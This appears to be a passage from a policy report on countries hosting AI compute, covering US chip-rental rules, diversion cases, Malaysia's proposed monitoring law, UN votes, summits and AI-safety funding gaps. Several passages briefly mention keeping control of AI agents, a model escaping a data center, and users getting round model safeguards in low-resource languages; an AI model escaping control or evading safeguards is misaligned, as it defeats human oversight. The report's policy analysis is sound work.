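Data centers that already rent more than the limit to Chinese companies have until about February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to obtain a license. Those that miss the deadline could "face future export restrictions." They would probably keep the chips they have but struggle to replace them. Morrison Foerster says the bureau makes contestable claims about the legality of earlier rentals, so some operators may also worry about penalties for those rentals.

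The bureau warns that rivals could use advanced models to develop "more effective weapons of mass destruction." But its remedy is to keep computing power away from particular companies, and the rental limit would not stop an American or Malaysian company from training a dangerous model. The rule also formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the export classification for model weights.

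### The UAE and India

The rule does not add the UAE or India to the countries that need new import licenses. India keeps its access through Country Group A:5. G42 and the other UAE buyers exempted in July remain exempt. But the rental limit applies in both countries.

In the UAE, the rental limit partly closes the gap that the July exemption left for remote customers, because the bureau put the limit in part 744 of US export law, which the exemption does not override. G42 can import chips without a license, but it would probably need one to supply a Chinese developer with more than the equivalent of 760 H100s. The US government might struggle to detect a violation, since the July rule does not require G42 to report its customers. The government would have to rely on G42's own tracking system, the company's American partners or intelligence.

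The bureau also says it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion by downgrading their export status, restricting imports from them or blacklisting companies. The UAE and India have more status to lose than Malaysia. Indian operators probably have few large Chinese customers, given India's treatment of Chinese apps since 2020, so the limit should affect them little.

### Johor's data centers

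Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, became a data center hub partly because Singapore paused approvals of new data centers from 2019 to 2022 to save land and electricity. Johor had about 10 megawatts of capacity in 2021. By 2024 the research company DC Byte counted more than a gigawatt, including sites that developers were still planning. Singapore had more than 1.4 gigawatts in operation around that time, so Malaysia was notable more for its growth than for its existing capacity.

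That growth has continued. Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion (roughly $30 billion) in data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). If the two figures are comparable, this is nearly a third of the almost $100 billion since 2021 reported in AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The country has 117 approved data center projects, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

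The Malaysian government controls the land, permits, water and electricity, but foreign companies control much of the rest. Operators in Johor include Singapore's Princeton Digital Group, Malaysia's YTL, and DayOne, which China's GDS spun off while keeping a minority stake. Microsoft has bought land there for its own data centers. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is a major customer. A Chinese customer may rent chips that a non-Chinese owner has installed in another company's building, so the government can have authority over a site without knowing who is using the chips.

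The prospect of the rule alone disrupted investment. On November 13, bankers said that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers had stalled (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). A bank may pause a loan because it cannot tell who will be allowed to rent the building, so the figure does not mean that half of Malaysia's demand is Chinese. But Mustaffa reports that projects counting on Chinese AI companies are now at risk.

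American companies could fill some of the empty space, since power and buildings are scarce and these companies need no license for their own chips. Malaysia might then lose little money, but it would lose bargaining power, because a government that can choose between American and Chinese customers can ask more of both.

### Megaspeed and other diversion cases

Stan reports that US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia hardware and American and Singaporean authorities were investigating it. Nvidia said at the time that it had found no evidence of diversion. Megaspeed drew news coverage again a week before the rule because one of its former executives was connected with Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia.

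Megaspeed is registered in Singapore but has used data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia, so no single government could easily see everything it did. Singapore could examine the company's accounts, while Malaysia and Indonesia could inspect the machines and demand the data center operators' records. If the chips stayed in those data centers and Chinese customers used them over the internet, that use may well have been legal under US law until November 2026.

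Other cases include suspected smuggling and lawful rental. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that went from suppliers to Singapore and then to Malaysia. The government valued the servers at about $390 million, more than 30 times the value of the shipment that Malaysian customs seized in October 2026. In June 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives and used about 300 rented Nvidia servers there to train models. If each server held eight H100s, that would be three times the new limit.

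Customs officers can stop servers at an airport but have no reason to stop an engineer carrying data. Only the data center operator can notice a customer who brings in data this way, and the November rule gives operators a reason to look for such customers.

### Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the Indonesian telecom company Indosat had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for a Jakarta data center, and that the Shanghai company INF Tech had arranged to use them. The purchase was about seven times the new limit. The deal appears to have been legal at the time, but a similar one would now need a license. Indonesia has taken part in international discussions of AI safety, signing the Bletchley Declaration and joining the policymakers' network that met in New Delhi, but neither step gave it officials who can inspect a data center.

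Thailand had some warning, since Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that the US government had drafted chip restrictions on Malaysia and Thailand. Earlier that year, TikTok had promised to invest $8.8 billion in Thai data centers over five years. The exemption for recommendation systems could protect much of that project, but not any large language models TikTok's parent company wanted to run there. Thailand has been more active on AI ethics than on frontier risk, and hosted UNESCO's global forum on AI ethics in 2025.

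Brazil is far from the Southeast Asian trade routes used in the diversion cases, but TikTok also plans a very large data center in its northeastern state of Ceará. Brazil has more diplomatic weight than Thailand or Malaysia, and its Senate passed a general AI bill in December 2024. Brazil could use such a law to require incident reports from data centers, but any data center owned by a Brazilian company would still depend on American licenses for its chips.

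### Singapore and Malaysia on frontier safety

Singapore has done far more than the other four countries on frontier safety. In 2024 it designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, an existing center with S$50 million in public funding, as its AI safety institute. Singapore then became a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes and helped lead joint exercises in which members tested the same models in several languages.

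In April 2025, Singapore also brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries, including rivals the United States and China, to discuss which safety problems most needed research. The resulting paper, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, covers three kinds of work: assessing a system's risks, building systems that are trustworthy from the start, and keeping control of them after release. Control includes monitoring a model, intervening when it misbehaves, and tracking what happens in the wider AI ecosystem. The organizers looked for research that competitors would benefit from sharing, just as aircraft makers share some safety information.

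The Consensus does not commit anyone to fund the research or follow its results, so it is weaker than a treaty or even a company's safety policy. But Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and others who work on catastrophic risk helped write it, and the Singaporean government supported it. It is a clearer case of engagement on catastrophic risk than anything in Malaysia.

Malaysia's digital minister called in New Delhi for agencies that can enforce standards. The country set up a National AI Office only in December 2024, with a broad mandate that includes promoting the use of AI. Malaysia's main contribution on safety has been regional, through the ASEAN AI Safety Network. AI Safety Asia, a non-profit that works across the region, trains officials and connects them with researchers. Its training could help Malaysia staff an agency, though no public rule or test in Malaysia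 can yet be traced to it.

Singapore's advantage over Malaysia was that it already had people who could do the work, rather than more money. The S$50 million for Singapore's center is about 0.1% of what Malaysia's data centers attracted in the first nine months of 2026. Singapore's government released AI Verify, a set of tools for testing AI systems, in 2022, so it had staff who understood testing before most governments took an interest. It also had strong universities and good relations with both the United States and China. The April 2025 meeting took place alongside a major machine learning conference that had already brought many of the researchers to Singapore.

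Malaysia's data center industry grew quickly, and the government treated it mainly as a source of investment. The trade ministry has led the response to the chip rule, while the digital ministry is responsible for AI safety. AI risk organizations had good reasons to go to Singapore, which had researchers and an interested government, but much of the new computing capacity was being built across the strait in Johor.

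Singapore is on the list of five countries despite its safety work. The US government was concerned about where chips and computing power ended up, which a safety institute that tests models does not track. Singapore was reviewing the controls the day after their release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

### Malaysia's proposed monitoring law

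Malaysia began to respond before the rule came out. On November 12, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government was considering a law that would let it monitor data centers and their use of high-performance chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Speaking in Shenzhen, China, two days after the rule's release, he told operators to comply and said Malaysia was asking Washington how the licenses would work and what data centers could do for third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). The next day, a deputy minister announced a review of chip shipments for illegal re-exports, according to Alhadjri and Zain's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (2026).

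Within about a week, Malaysia had gone from hosting a data center boom to asking a foreign government what its companies were allowed to do. It could have refused to cooperate, but customers come to Johor for American chips, and the bureau had threatened further penalties. Malaysia has much less influence over Washington than over a company that wants land and electricity, and any demand it makes of an American company now has to take that into account.

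American pressure has also led Malaysia to supervise chips more closely. In July 2025, ten days after the report of draft US restrictions, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export American AI chips or move them through the country. Customs officers enforced the requirement in October 2026, citing a missing permit when they seized the servers at Kuala Lumpur airport.

The proposed law could go further, because monitoring how a data center uses its chips requires inspectors and access to records. Malaysia would mostly want this monitoring to prove to the United States that chips are not reaching China. The law could also require operators to give notice of very large training runs, which the same inspectors could enforce, and to name someone who can shut down a model at any hour. The extra cost would be small if the government was already collecting customer records and chip counts. Adding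 these duties would be harder after companies had built their systems around a narrower law.

Malaysia might design the law only to satisfy Washington. Officials might then collect every customer's nationality without learning what any of them was training. A monitoring agency with access to server records could also become a target for spies or be used to take trade secrets, so American and Chinese customers would both want limits on what it could see. Inspectors could do most of their work with information on customers, chip numbers and the size of computing jobs, without access to the models.

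Good supervision might eventually help Malaysia get easier access to chips. When the United States upgraded the UAE in July, it cited the country's system for controlling sensitive goods, although Emirati investment and support in the war probably mattered more. Malaysia has less of both to offer, so reliable inspections are one of its better arguments. It can make its case to the bureau during the public comment period, which ends on January 19, 2027.

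Malaysia would also need people to run the system, and Singapore is the obvious place to find help. Teoh reports that the two governments were already working with each other and the United States against chip smuggling. Singapore's institute could train Malaysian inspectors to tell a recommendation system from a language model, and AI Safety Asia could bring officials from Indonesia and Thailand to the same course.

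## Votes at the United Nations and the summits of 2027 and 2028

Compute hosts have little say over American chip rules, but they have votes in the UN General Assembly. The Assembly and its committees have voted on AI several times since 2024, and the hosts did not decide the result of any recent vote. The UAE is also about to gain influence by co-chairing the next global AI summit, in Geneva in June 2027, and hosting the following one in 2028.

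### What resolutions and treaties can do

General Assembly resolutions are recommendations that states can ignore. But the Assembly can create UN bodies, set their tasks and decide how long they last. In August 2025 it established a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance in a single resolution, according to UN Press' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The panel's 40 members serve for three years and publish an annual report on the evidence. The dialogue brings together governments, companies and researchers. Brookings reports that the dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The Assembly will have to decide whether to continue it.

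A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and some treaties cannot take effect until particular states join. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, for example, needs ratification by 44 named countries, including India, which has never signed it. If an AI treaty required ratification by the countries with the most compute, India or the UAE could block it by staying out. If it took effect without them, a developer could avoid its rules by training its models in Jamnagar or Abu Dhabi. The drafters would therefore want the host countries to join early, and the hosts could ask for something in return.

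The talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator, show how hard it is to get from a resolution to a treaty. In 2025, 156 states voted for a resolution on these weapons in a General Assembly committee and 5 voted against, according to *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. The number in favor rose to 163 a year later, according to the group's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

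In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged more than 120 governments to negotiate binding rules on killer robots, according to *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). These governments belong to a weapons convention that works by consensus, so a few members can block what a large majority wants. The United States and Russia objected, and the final agreement left open whether future rules would be binding, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (CNA, 2026).

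### How the hosts voted

Press reports on UN votes name the opponents of a text more often than its supporters, so some positions in the table are inferences. The last column shows how many states would have had to switch from yes to no to defeat the text. The "other six hosts" are the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil.

| Vote | Yes–no–abstain | United States | China | India | Other six hosts | Switches to defeat it |
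|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI (committee, November 2025) | 166–5–5 | No | Not reported | Yes | Not reported | 81 |
| AI in nuclear command (December 2025) | 118–9–44 | No | Abstained | Probably abstained | None voted no | 55 |
| Members of the scientific panel (February 2026) | 117–2–2 | No | Yes | Yes or absent | Yes or absent | 58 |
| Russian draft on AI governance (committee, November 2026) | 79–57–47 | No | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 11 |

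The Russian draft had the narrowest majority, and even on that vote the hosts could not have changed the result. If all seven had been among its supporters and had voted against it instead, it would still have passed by 72 votes to 64. If Singapore and Thailand had also switched, it would have passed by 70 to 66.

Hosts have more influence before a vote. All nine of these countries belong to the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that often agrees on a common position. India or Brazil can therefore shape a text that most of the UN's members support. In February 2026 Uruguay, speaking for the bloc on the scientific panel, asked for the fair inclusion of developing countries in AI governance, according to UN Press' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). A line about the security of large data centers would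 be more likely to survive if a host proposed it inside the bloc than if a European government proposed it on the floor.

### Nuclear command and military AI

The vote on nuclear command addressed the catastrophic risk of an AI system contributing to a nuclear launch. The resolution calls for humans to keep control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. UN Press reported that nine countries opposed it, among them the United States, Russia, Britain and France.

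All nuclear weapons states abstained or voted against, according to RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore. Neither China nor India was among the nine opponents. China must therefore have abstained, and India probably did too, though the term "nuclear weapons states" sometimes excludes India.

The states that could carry out the resolution are therefore the ones that did not support it. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, describes the resolution as a cautious step toward reducing risk, limited by rivalry and by the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. RSIS thinks the resolution has at least created a place to keep discussing the subject. India's position matters most here because it is the only host with nuclear weapons, so an Indian promise to keep humans in control of launch decisions would do more than another vote in favor from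 Malaysia.

India has been more supportive on military AI in general. It voted for the 2025 draft, which the United States and Russia opposed, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). But it abstained in separate votes on two paragraphs. *India's Explanations of Vote* (2025), from the Permanent Mission of India to the UN, explains that India accepts international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) but not obligations under human rights law during armed conflict. A proposal on AI weapons that relies on human rights law is therefore likely to lose India's support, even if India agrees with its purpose.

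### The scientific panel and the Russian draft

The United States demanded a recorded vote on the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI and called the panel and the UN dialogue on AI governance a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence." Only Paraguay joined it in voting against the panel. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

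Another 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote, and some hosts may have stayed away to avoid annoying Washington. Still, they did not side with it, and this seems to have done them little harm. The UAE got its easier access to chips five months later, and Qatar got its allowance in November. A host that wants to support the UN's work on AI can probably do so without losing its chips, at least while that work produces only reports.

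The result also shows the limits of majority support, since the United States, the panel's main opponent, has far more AI compute than the 117 supporters combined. Although the panel can publish its findings without American approval, it cannot force American companies to give it access to their models.

The November 2026 draft divided the Assembly more evenly. Russia proposed it in the committee that handles economic matters. The draft affirms the UN's role in discussing non-military AI and supports the panel and the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). It also warns against a few companies and states monopolizing AI, a Russian diplomat told the Russian online newspaper Vek. Vek reports 42 abstentions instead of 47, but 47 fits better with the 183 or 184 countries that took part in most of the committee's other votes that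 day. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

The objections were mostly about procedure. The European Union complained that the draft tried to influence a separate UN review of digital policy before governments had discussed it. Zambia said it abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second global dialogue. Qatar or the UAE could pay for those delegations with a tiny fraction of what a data center costs, and would earn some goodwill and influence over the meeting.

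### What Brazil did on nuclear verification

A host can also propose a new body. In 2025 Brazil and Norway sponsored a draft to set up a group of scientific and technical experts on nuclear disarmament verification, which means checking that a country has really dismantled its warheads. The First Committee approved it by 167 votes to 2, with the United States and Russia against, according to the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). All seven hosts and China voted in favor, though India voted against two paragraphs in separate votes.

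Governments would face a similar problem with any agreement to limit AI training, because they would have to check what a data center is computing without learning the customer's secrets. Brazil could propose an expert group on that problem and cite its nuclear proposal as a precedent. American opposition would not stop the Assembly from creating the group, but it would limit what the experts could learn, because most of the chips and the companies that design them are American. Hosts could partly make up for this by letting the experts test methods in their data centers. India's government could offer some chips from its public pool without asking any foreign company.

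No host appears to have made such a proposal. Making one would take several months of negotiation and a few diplomats who understand the technical problem.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired it. Delegations from 163 countries attended, with more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026).

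It opened with the scientific panel's preliminary report. The panel, co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, warned that safeguards, including reliable methods of controlling AI agents, are not keeping pace with what AI can do. It estimates that the length of the software tasks agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, a rate that would make the tasks three to eight times as long in a year. The panel also argues that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act.

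Bengio and Ressa deliberately made no policy recommendations, because they thought recommendations would politicize the panel's evidence. This probably helps the panel keep the trust of governments that disagree about regulation. But it leaves governments to decide what to do about the warning, and most of them came to Geneva with another priority. The organizers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). (Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the computers, skills and institutions to use and govern AI.)

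CADE lists the recurring themes of the co-chairs' summary as the AI gap between rich and poor countries, capacity and infrastructure, human rights and the protection of children, and international cooperation. Catastrophic risk is not on that list, although one of the four main sessions was about safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The summary also records calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills.

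The accounts of the meeting do not list these requests by country, but the hosts' neighbors and allies clearly shared them. The South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental think tank whose members include India, Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, asked for financing, measurable progress and help with capacity-building. China had already urged the scientific panel to make capacity-building a core issue.

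Capacity-building can also serve AI safety, because a country needs trained people and computers to test a model for dangerous capabilities. The compute hosts are well placed to advance both. The UAE, for example, could offer one percent of the chips planned for the first stage of Stargate UAE as aid. That would be about 2,500 H100-equivalents, enough to run many safety tests for researchers in Kenya or Indonesia. The UAE would get credit for generosity, and more countries would learn to recognize a dangerous model.

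### Arguments about the dialogue's value

Aneja and Gupta (2026), both of India's Digital Futures Lab, doubt that the dialogue can achieve much in its present form. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they point out that the UN has no authority to turn the discussion into enforceable commitments. They also think the meeting assumed too readily that more access to AI is good, and said too little about which companies and governments are responsible for AI's harms. They want the UN to set clear expectations for frontier AI companies, including mandatory disclosures and enforceable limits.

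They also criticize the absence of the United States, although an adviser from the White House science office spoke in Geneva and stressed adoption and economic growth. Their broader point still holds, since a junior delegation could not have negotiated anything.

Participants at a later meeting that Brookings helped organize were more positive. Several thought the panel's report had moved the UN's discussion beyond capacity-building to safety and security. Some saw the dialogue as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract.

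Aneja and Gupta's most useful proposal is that the dialogue give governments practical tools, such as rules for disclosing information about models, standards for public purchasing and systems for reporting incidents. A host could adopt these in its own law without relying on UN enforcement. Malaysia is already considering a data center law and India an AI law, and both could start from a template for incident reporting that other governments had discussed in New York.

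In September 2026, 128 delegations raised AI in the General Assembly's annual debate, up from five four years earlier, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). More delegations spoke about AI than about climate change. The Assembly's president said that many had described AI as a question of governance, but he summed up what they wanted as governance that is inclusive and attentive to developing countries. These speeches are a weak guide to how many governments would accept a limit on AI development.

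### Guterres's deadline and the Paris Call

On November 23, 2026, Guterres called on governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will decide whether to pursue the idea. The New York dialogue in May and the Geneva summit in June both fall within that year, but neither can adopt a binding framework. The most realistic result by November 2027 is an Assembly resolution that starts negotiations. A compute host would be a useful sponsor because it could speak both for developing countries and for countries with data centers to protect.

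A smaller group had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security two weeks earlier. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. They were ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and six countries, including France and Canada. Since France and Canada are not among the nine compute hosts, at most four of the hosts can have signed.

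A host can benefit without signing. The UAE could ask OpenAI to send it the same alerts whenever an incident involves a model running in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI has already accepted the principle, so it would find the request hard to refuse.

### Rival forums

The hosts can also take part in other forums. France invited India and Brazil to participate throughout the G7 summit in June 2026, where governments discussed supply chains, AI infrastructure and sharing information on incidents. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative that will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. The United States prefers its own partnerships, such as Pax Silica.

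This competition gives hosts some leverage, since both Washington and Beijing want members. It also means a rule adopted in one forum may not cover the other side's companies. The UN is slower and weaker than either alternative, but the United States, China and all of the hosts already belong to it, which matters more than speed for an emergency contact list that has to include everyone.

### Power over the agenda

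Agenda-setting is the power to decide what a meeting discusses, as distinct from what it concludes. The host of an AI summit chooses the theme, organizes the working groups, invites most of the guests and prepares the first draft of the declaration. It can also ask companies for particular promises. South Korea used these powers to obtain safety policies from companies, and France and India later used them to move the summits away from catastrophic risk.

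The host's power is limited because other governments can refuse to sign, and officials usually weaken a draft to keep their support. But a host can leave a subject such as loss of control off the program much more easily than it can get it adopted, because it can decline to schedule a session without persuading anyone.

The 2027 summit will take place on June 21 and 22 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust," according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), an announcement by BAKOM, Switzerland's communications office. The summit's two priorities are AI's opportunities for prosperity and AI's "trustworthy, responsible and safe use." The word "use" could exclude some of the worst dangers, which arise before anyone uses a model, during training or through theft of its weights. But the Swiss government says it has kept the framework open enough to respond to new developments, so these subjects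 could still fit.

Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the European physics laboratory CERN until 2025, will help shape the summit's scientific and political direction. She has experience getting many governments to share expensive machines and publish the results. The announcement doesn't describe the UAE's role, and it is unclear how the UAE and Switzerland will divide the work.

The UAE announced both of its roles during the New Delhi summit. Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit* (2026) reports that the UAE wants to build capacity in developing countries, speed up AI adoption and encourage safe and ethical use. These aims are broad enough to include catastrophic risk or to leave it out.

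### What the UAE might include or leave out

Through G42 and MGX, the Emirati government has a stake in both the chips and the companies that use them. It would probably welcome a discussion of protecting data centers from attack, because it spent much of 2026 worrying about Iranian missiles. It has much less reason to schedule a discussion of whether a host government might copy the models inside those data centers, or of what a chip owner should do if a customer trains something dangerous.

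Switzerland has fewer of these interests, which makes Geneva the better place to raise the duties of data center hosts. Companies promised in Seoul to publish safety policies by the next summit, and governments in Geneva could make a similar promise about data centers, with reports due at the UAE summit in 2028. Each data center host would name an official whom developers can call at any hour and describe how it checks the security of sites that hold frontier models. The UAE would receive the reports as summit host, so failing to submit its own would be embarrassing.

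The same pressure would apply to Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which missed the Seoul deadline for a safety policy. In 2028, the UAE could hardly ask other countries' companies to keep their promises if its own institute still had not kept the one it made in 2024. An AI risk organization could offer to help write the policy now, as METR and SaferAI did for G42.

The UAE may treat the summit mainly as a trade show, which is how participants described the one in New Delhi. Its government wants investors and customers, and a program focused on disasters would not attract them. It is more likely to accept a request for one closed meeting on emergencies, alongside the exhibition, than a request to change the summit's theme.

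### Who is preparing

AI Safety Connect is the most obvious organization to take this on, because it already works at the summits and the General Assembly. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a non-profit that briefs diplomats on advanced AI, works in Geneva, where the 2027 summit will take place.

Experts from the UAE and Singapore also sit on the UN's scientific panel, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General proposes experts to serve on scientific panel on AI* (2026). They serve in a personal capacity and cannot speak for their governments, but they can explain the evidence to officials at home. Between its annual reports, the panel plans to publish shorter papers on the environment, child safety and how well governance measures work. A host country could ask for another on data center security.

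None of these organizations has publicly announced a program for the Emirati officials who will plan the 2028 summit. They could easily begin at "Road to Geneva," a series of preparatory events that Switzerland is holding, open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Organizers can list their own events on the Geneva summit's website, so an organization could hold one where Emirati, Indian and Malaysian officials rehearse together what they would do if a model escaped from a data center on their territory.

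## How much risk organizations work with these countries, and why not more

The lack of a public program for the Emirati officials who will plan the 2028 summit is typical. By every available count, AI risk organizations devote very little of their staff and money to the Gulf, India and Southeast Asia. About 1% of one major funder's grants in 2025 went to these regions, all to one organization in Singapore. These counts are rough and don't show why the share is so small.

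### Staff and local groups

About 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in September 2025, up from roughly 400 in 2022, according to an estimate covering just over 100 organizations. About 500 of them worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical subjects. None of the organizations appears to have its headquarters in the Gulf, India or Southeast Asia. Five are in China, with about 45 staff.

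The estimate of zero is too low because it leaves out Singapore's AI safety institute, although it includes the British one and the European AI Office. It also omits AI Safety Asia and the Singapore AI Safety Hub, which offers shared offices and events. Its compiler found organizations through web searches and counted staff by organization, so the estimate doesn't show how many people in London or Washington spend part of their time on the UAE. A March 2026 directory of the field, with more than 250 entries, lists AI Safety Asia and the Singapore AI Safety Hub, as well as WhiteBox Research, which trains researchers in the Philippines. None of the directory's descriptions mentions India or a Gulf state.

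Local groups, where students and professionals meet to discuss AI safety, are easier to locate by country. More than 100 exist worldwide, according to *Bryce Robertson's Shortform*. The table shows how many are in selected countries, based on *In-person AI safety communities*, Alignment Ecosystem Development's volunteer-maintained list.

| Country | Local groups |
|---|---|
| UAE | 1 |
| Saudi Arabia and Qatar | 0 |
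| India | 3 |
| Singapore | 2 |
| Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand | 0 |
| Brazil | 2 |
| Vietnam | 3 |
| Netherlands | 10 |

The nine host countries have eight groups in total, fewer than the Netherlands, which has about 18 million people. Vietnam has as many groups as India without a comparable data center boom, so groups seem to form where a few students take an interest rather than where companies build data centers.

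The number of groups in a country is a weak measure of influence, because a reading club at an Indian engineering college counts the same as AI Safety UAE, which meets monthly in Dubai and invites policymakers as well as researchers. But groups are one way people enter the field, so a country with none is likely to produce fewer specialists its government could later hire.

### Grants

There appears to be no published total for AI risk funding in these countries. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of the main funders, does not break down any funder's grants by country. It lists 232 grants worth about $409 million in 2025 from two funds at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is by far the largest funder of work on AI risk. Coefficient plans to allocate $1 billion to catastrophic risks in 2026.

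The best partial count comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller funder that distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who spoke in New Delhi. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists the recipients of $34.33 million, 86% of which went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The Singapore AI Safety Hub was due to receive $336,000, about 1% of the total. No other recipient is clearly located in the Gulf, India or Southeast Asia. The Oxford China Policy Lab was due $719,000, more than twice as much as the Singapore hub, and the ILINA Program, which trains African researchers, was due $369,000.

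A count by location misses some relevant work. METR and SaferAI, which helped G42 write its safety policy, received grants in the same round. So did the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, GovAI, The Future Society, the Simon Institute and IAPS, which have all done some work on these countries or at the summits and UN meetings that those countries attend. Counting all the money granted to these seven organizations would raise the share to about 10%. The true figure is between 1% and 10%, probably much closer to 1%, because most of these organizations' work concerns American, British, European or Chinese AI.

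The Astralis Foundation, a newer funder, could change this. It names AI safety capacity and international cooperation in Asia, including China, as a priority. Manifund reports that the foundation distributed more than $30 million to more than 15 organizations in its first 18 months and aimed for around $100 million by the end of 2026. Manifund names three of the recipients, the Singapore AI Safety Hub and two that are in Europe or work on it, but does not report how much of the money goes to Asia.

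Organizations in the region sometimes ask for very little money. AI Safety Asia requested $60,000, half of it for staff, for a ministerial session on AI emergencies at the New Delhi summit, follow-up calls and a memo to participants. Coefficient's average grant in 2025 was nearly $1.8 million, about 30 times as much.

### What the counts miss

Private diplomacy is the largest gap in the public record. AI Safety Asia planned two or three closed-door calls with interested governments after its session, and its memo was to stay confidential. Even if the plan had fully worked, outsiders would have seen little beyond a 55-minute panel. Officials may also talk more freely when their meetings are not made public. The record therefore shows the minimum amount of engagement, though dozens of full-time staff working on the Gulf would very likely have left more trace.

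Job advertisements are even less informative, because they name the city where the job is based but rarely the countries it concerns. Nobody appears to have counted vacancies by region. According to Manifund, the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI and funds some safety work, was advertising 15 jobs at the start of November 2026, all in San Francisco. Someone in that office could still specialize in India, but from 12 or 13 time zones away.

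Any total for India also depends on what counts as catastrophic risk work. A project that tests whether chatbots refuse dangerous requests in Hindi could fit that category or count as language work. Since the total is so low, a few such projects would change it considerably.

### Governance research and researchers from the region

The counts support the claim that few people work on catastrophic risk in these countries, except in Singapore. People who call these countries neglected often combine this claim with two others that the counts do not support: that few people work on AI governance of any kind there, and that few people from these countries take part in the field.

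There is plenty of work on AI governance. Washington think tanks write regularly about Gulf AI. The Middle East Institute's *AI, the Gulf, and the US* explains it as a hedge against the decline of oil, and the Arab Gulf States Institute's *Renewed Indications of U.S.-Gulf AI Alignment* covers the chip deals. The American Security Project's *The United States’ Precarious AI Strategy in the Middle East* is mainly about keeping technology from China, but the data security it recommends would also help protect model weights. In India, the Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance, 2025* (2026), a yearly review, finds that companies usually put speed ahead of safety. The Global Center on AI Governance lists a project with Meta on aligning AI governance in Africa, the Middle East and Türkiye.

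Some of this work comes close to catastrophic risk. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) describes a meeting of 180 people held the day after the UN dialogue in Geneva. Most sessions were about human rights and the use of AI products, but participants also asked for agreed red lines, obligations for developers to keep their systems controllable, and a "safety architecture that does not concentrate expertise and resources in the West." Participants in one session noted that users can get around a model's safeguards much more easily in languages with little training data. An AI risk organization looking for partners would find many people at that meeting who already cared about part of its subject.

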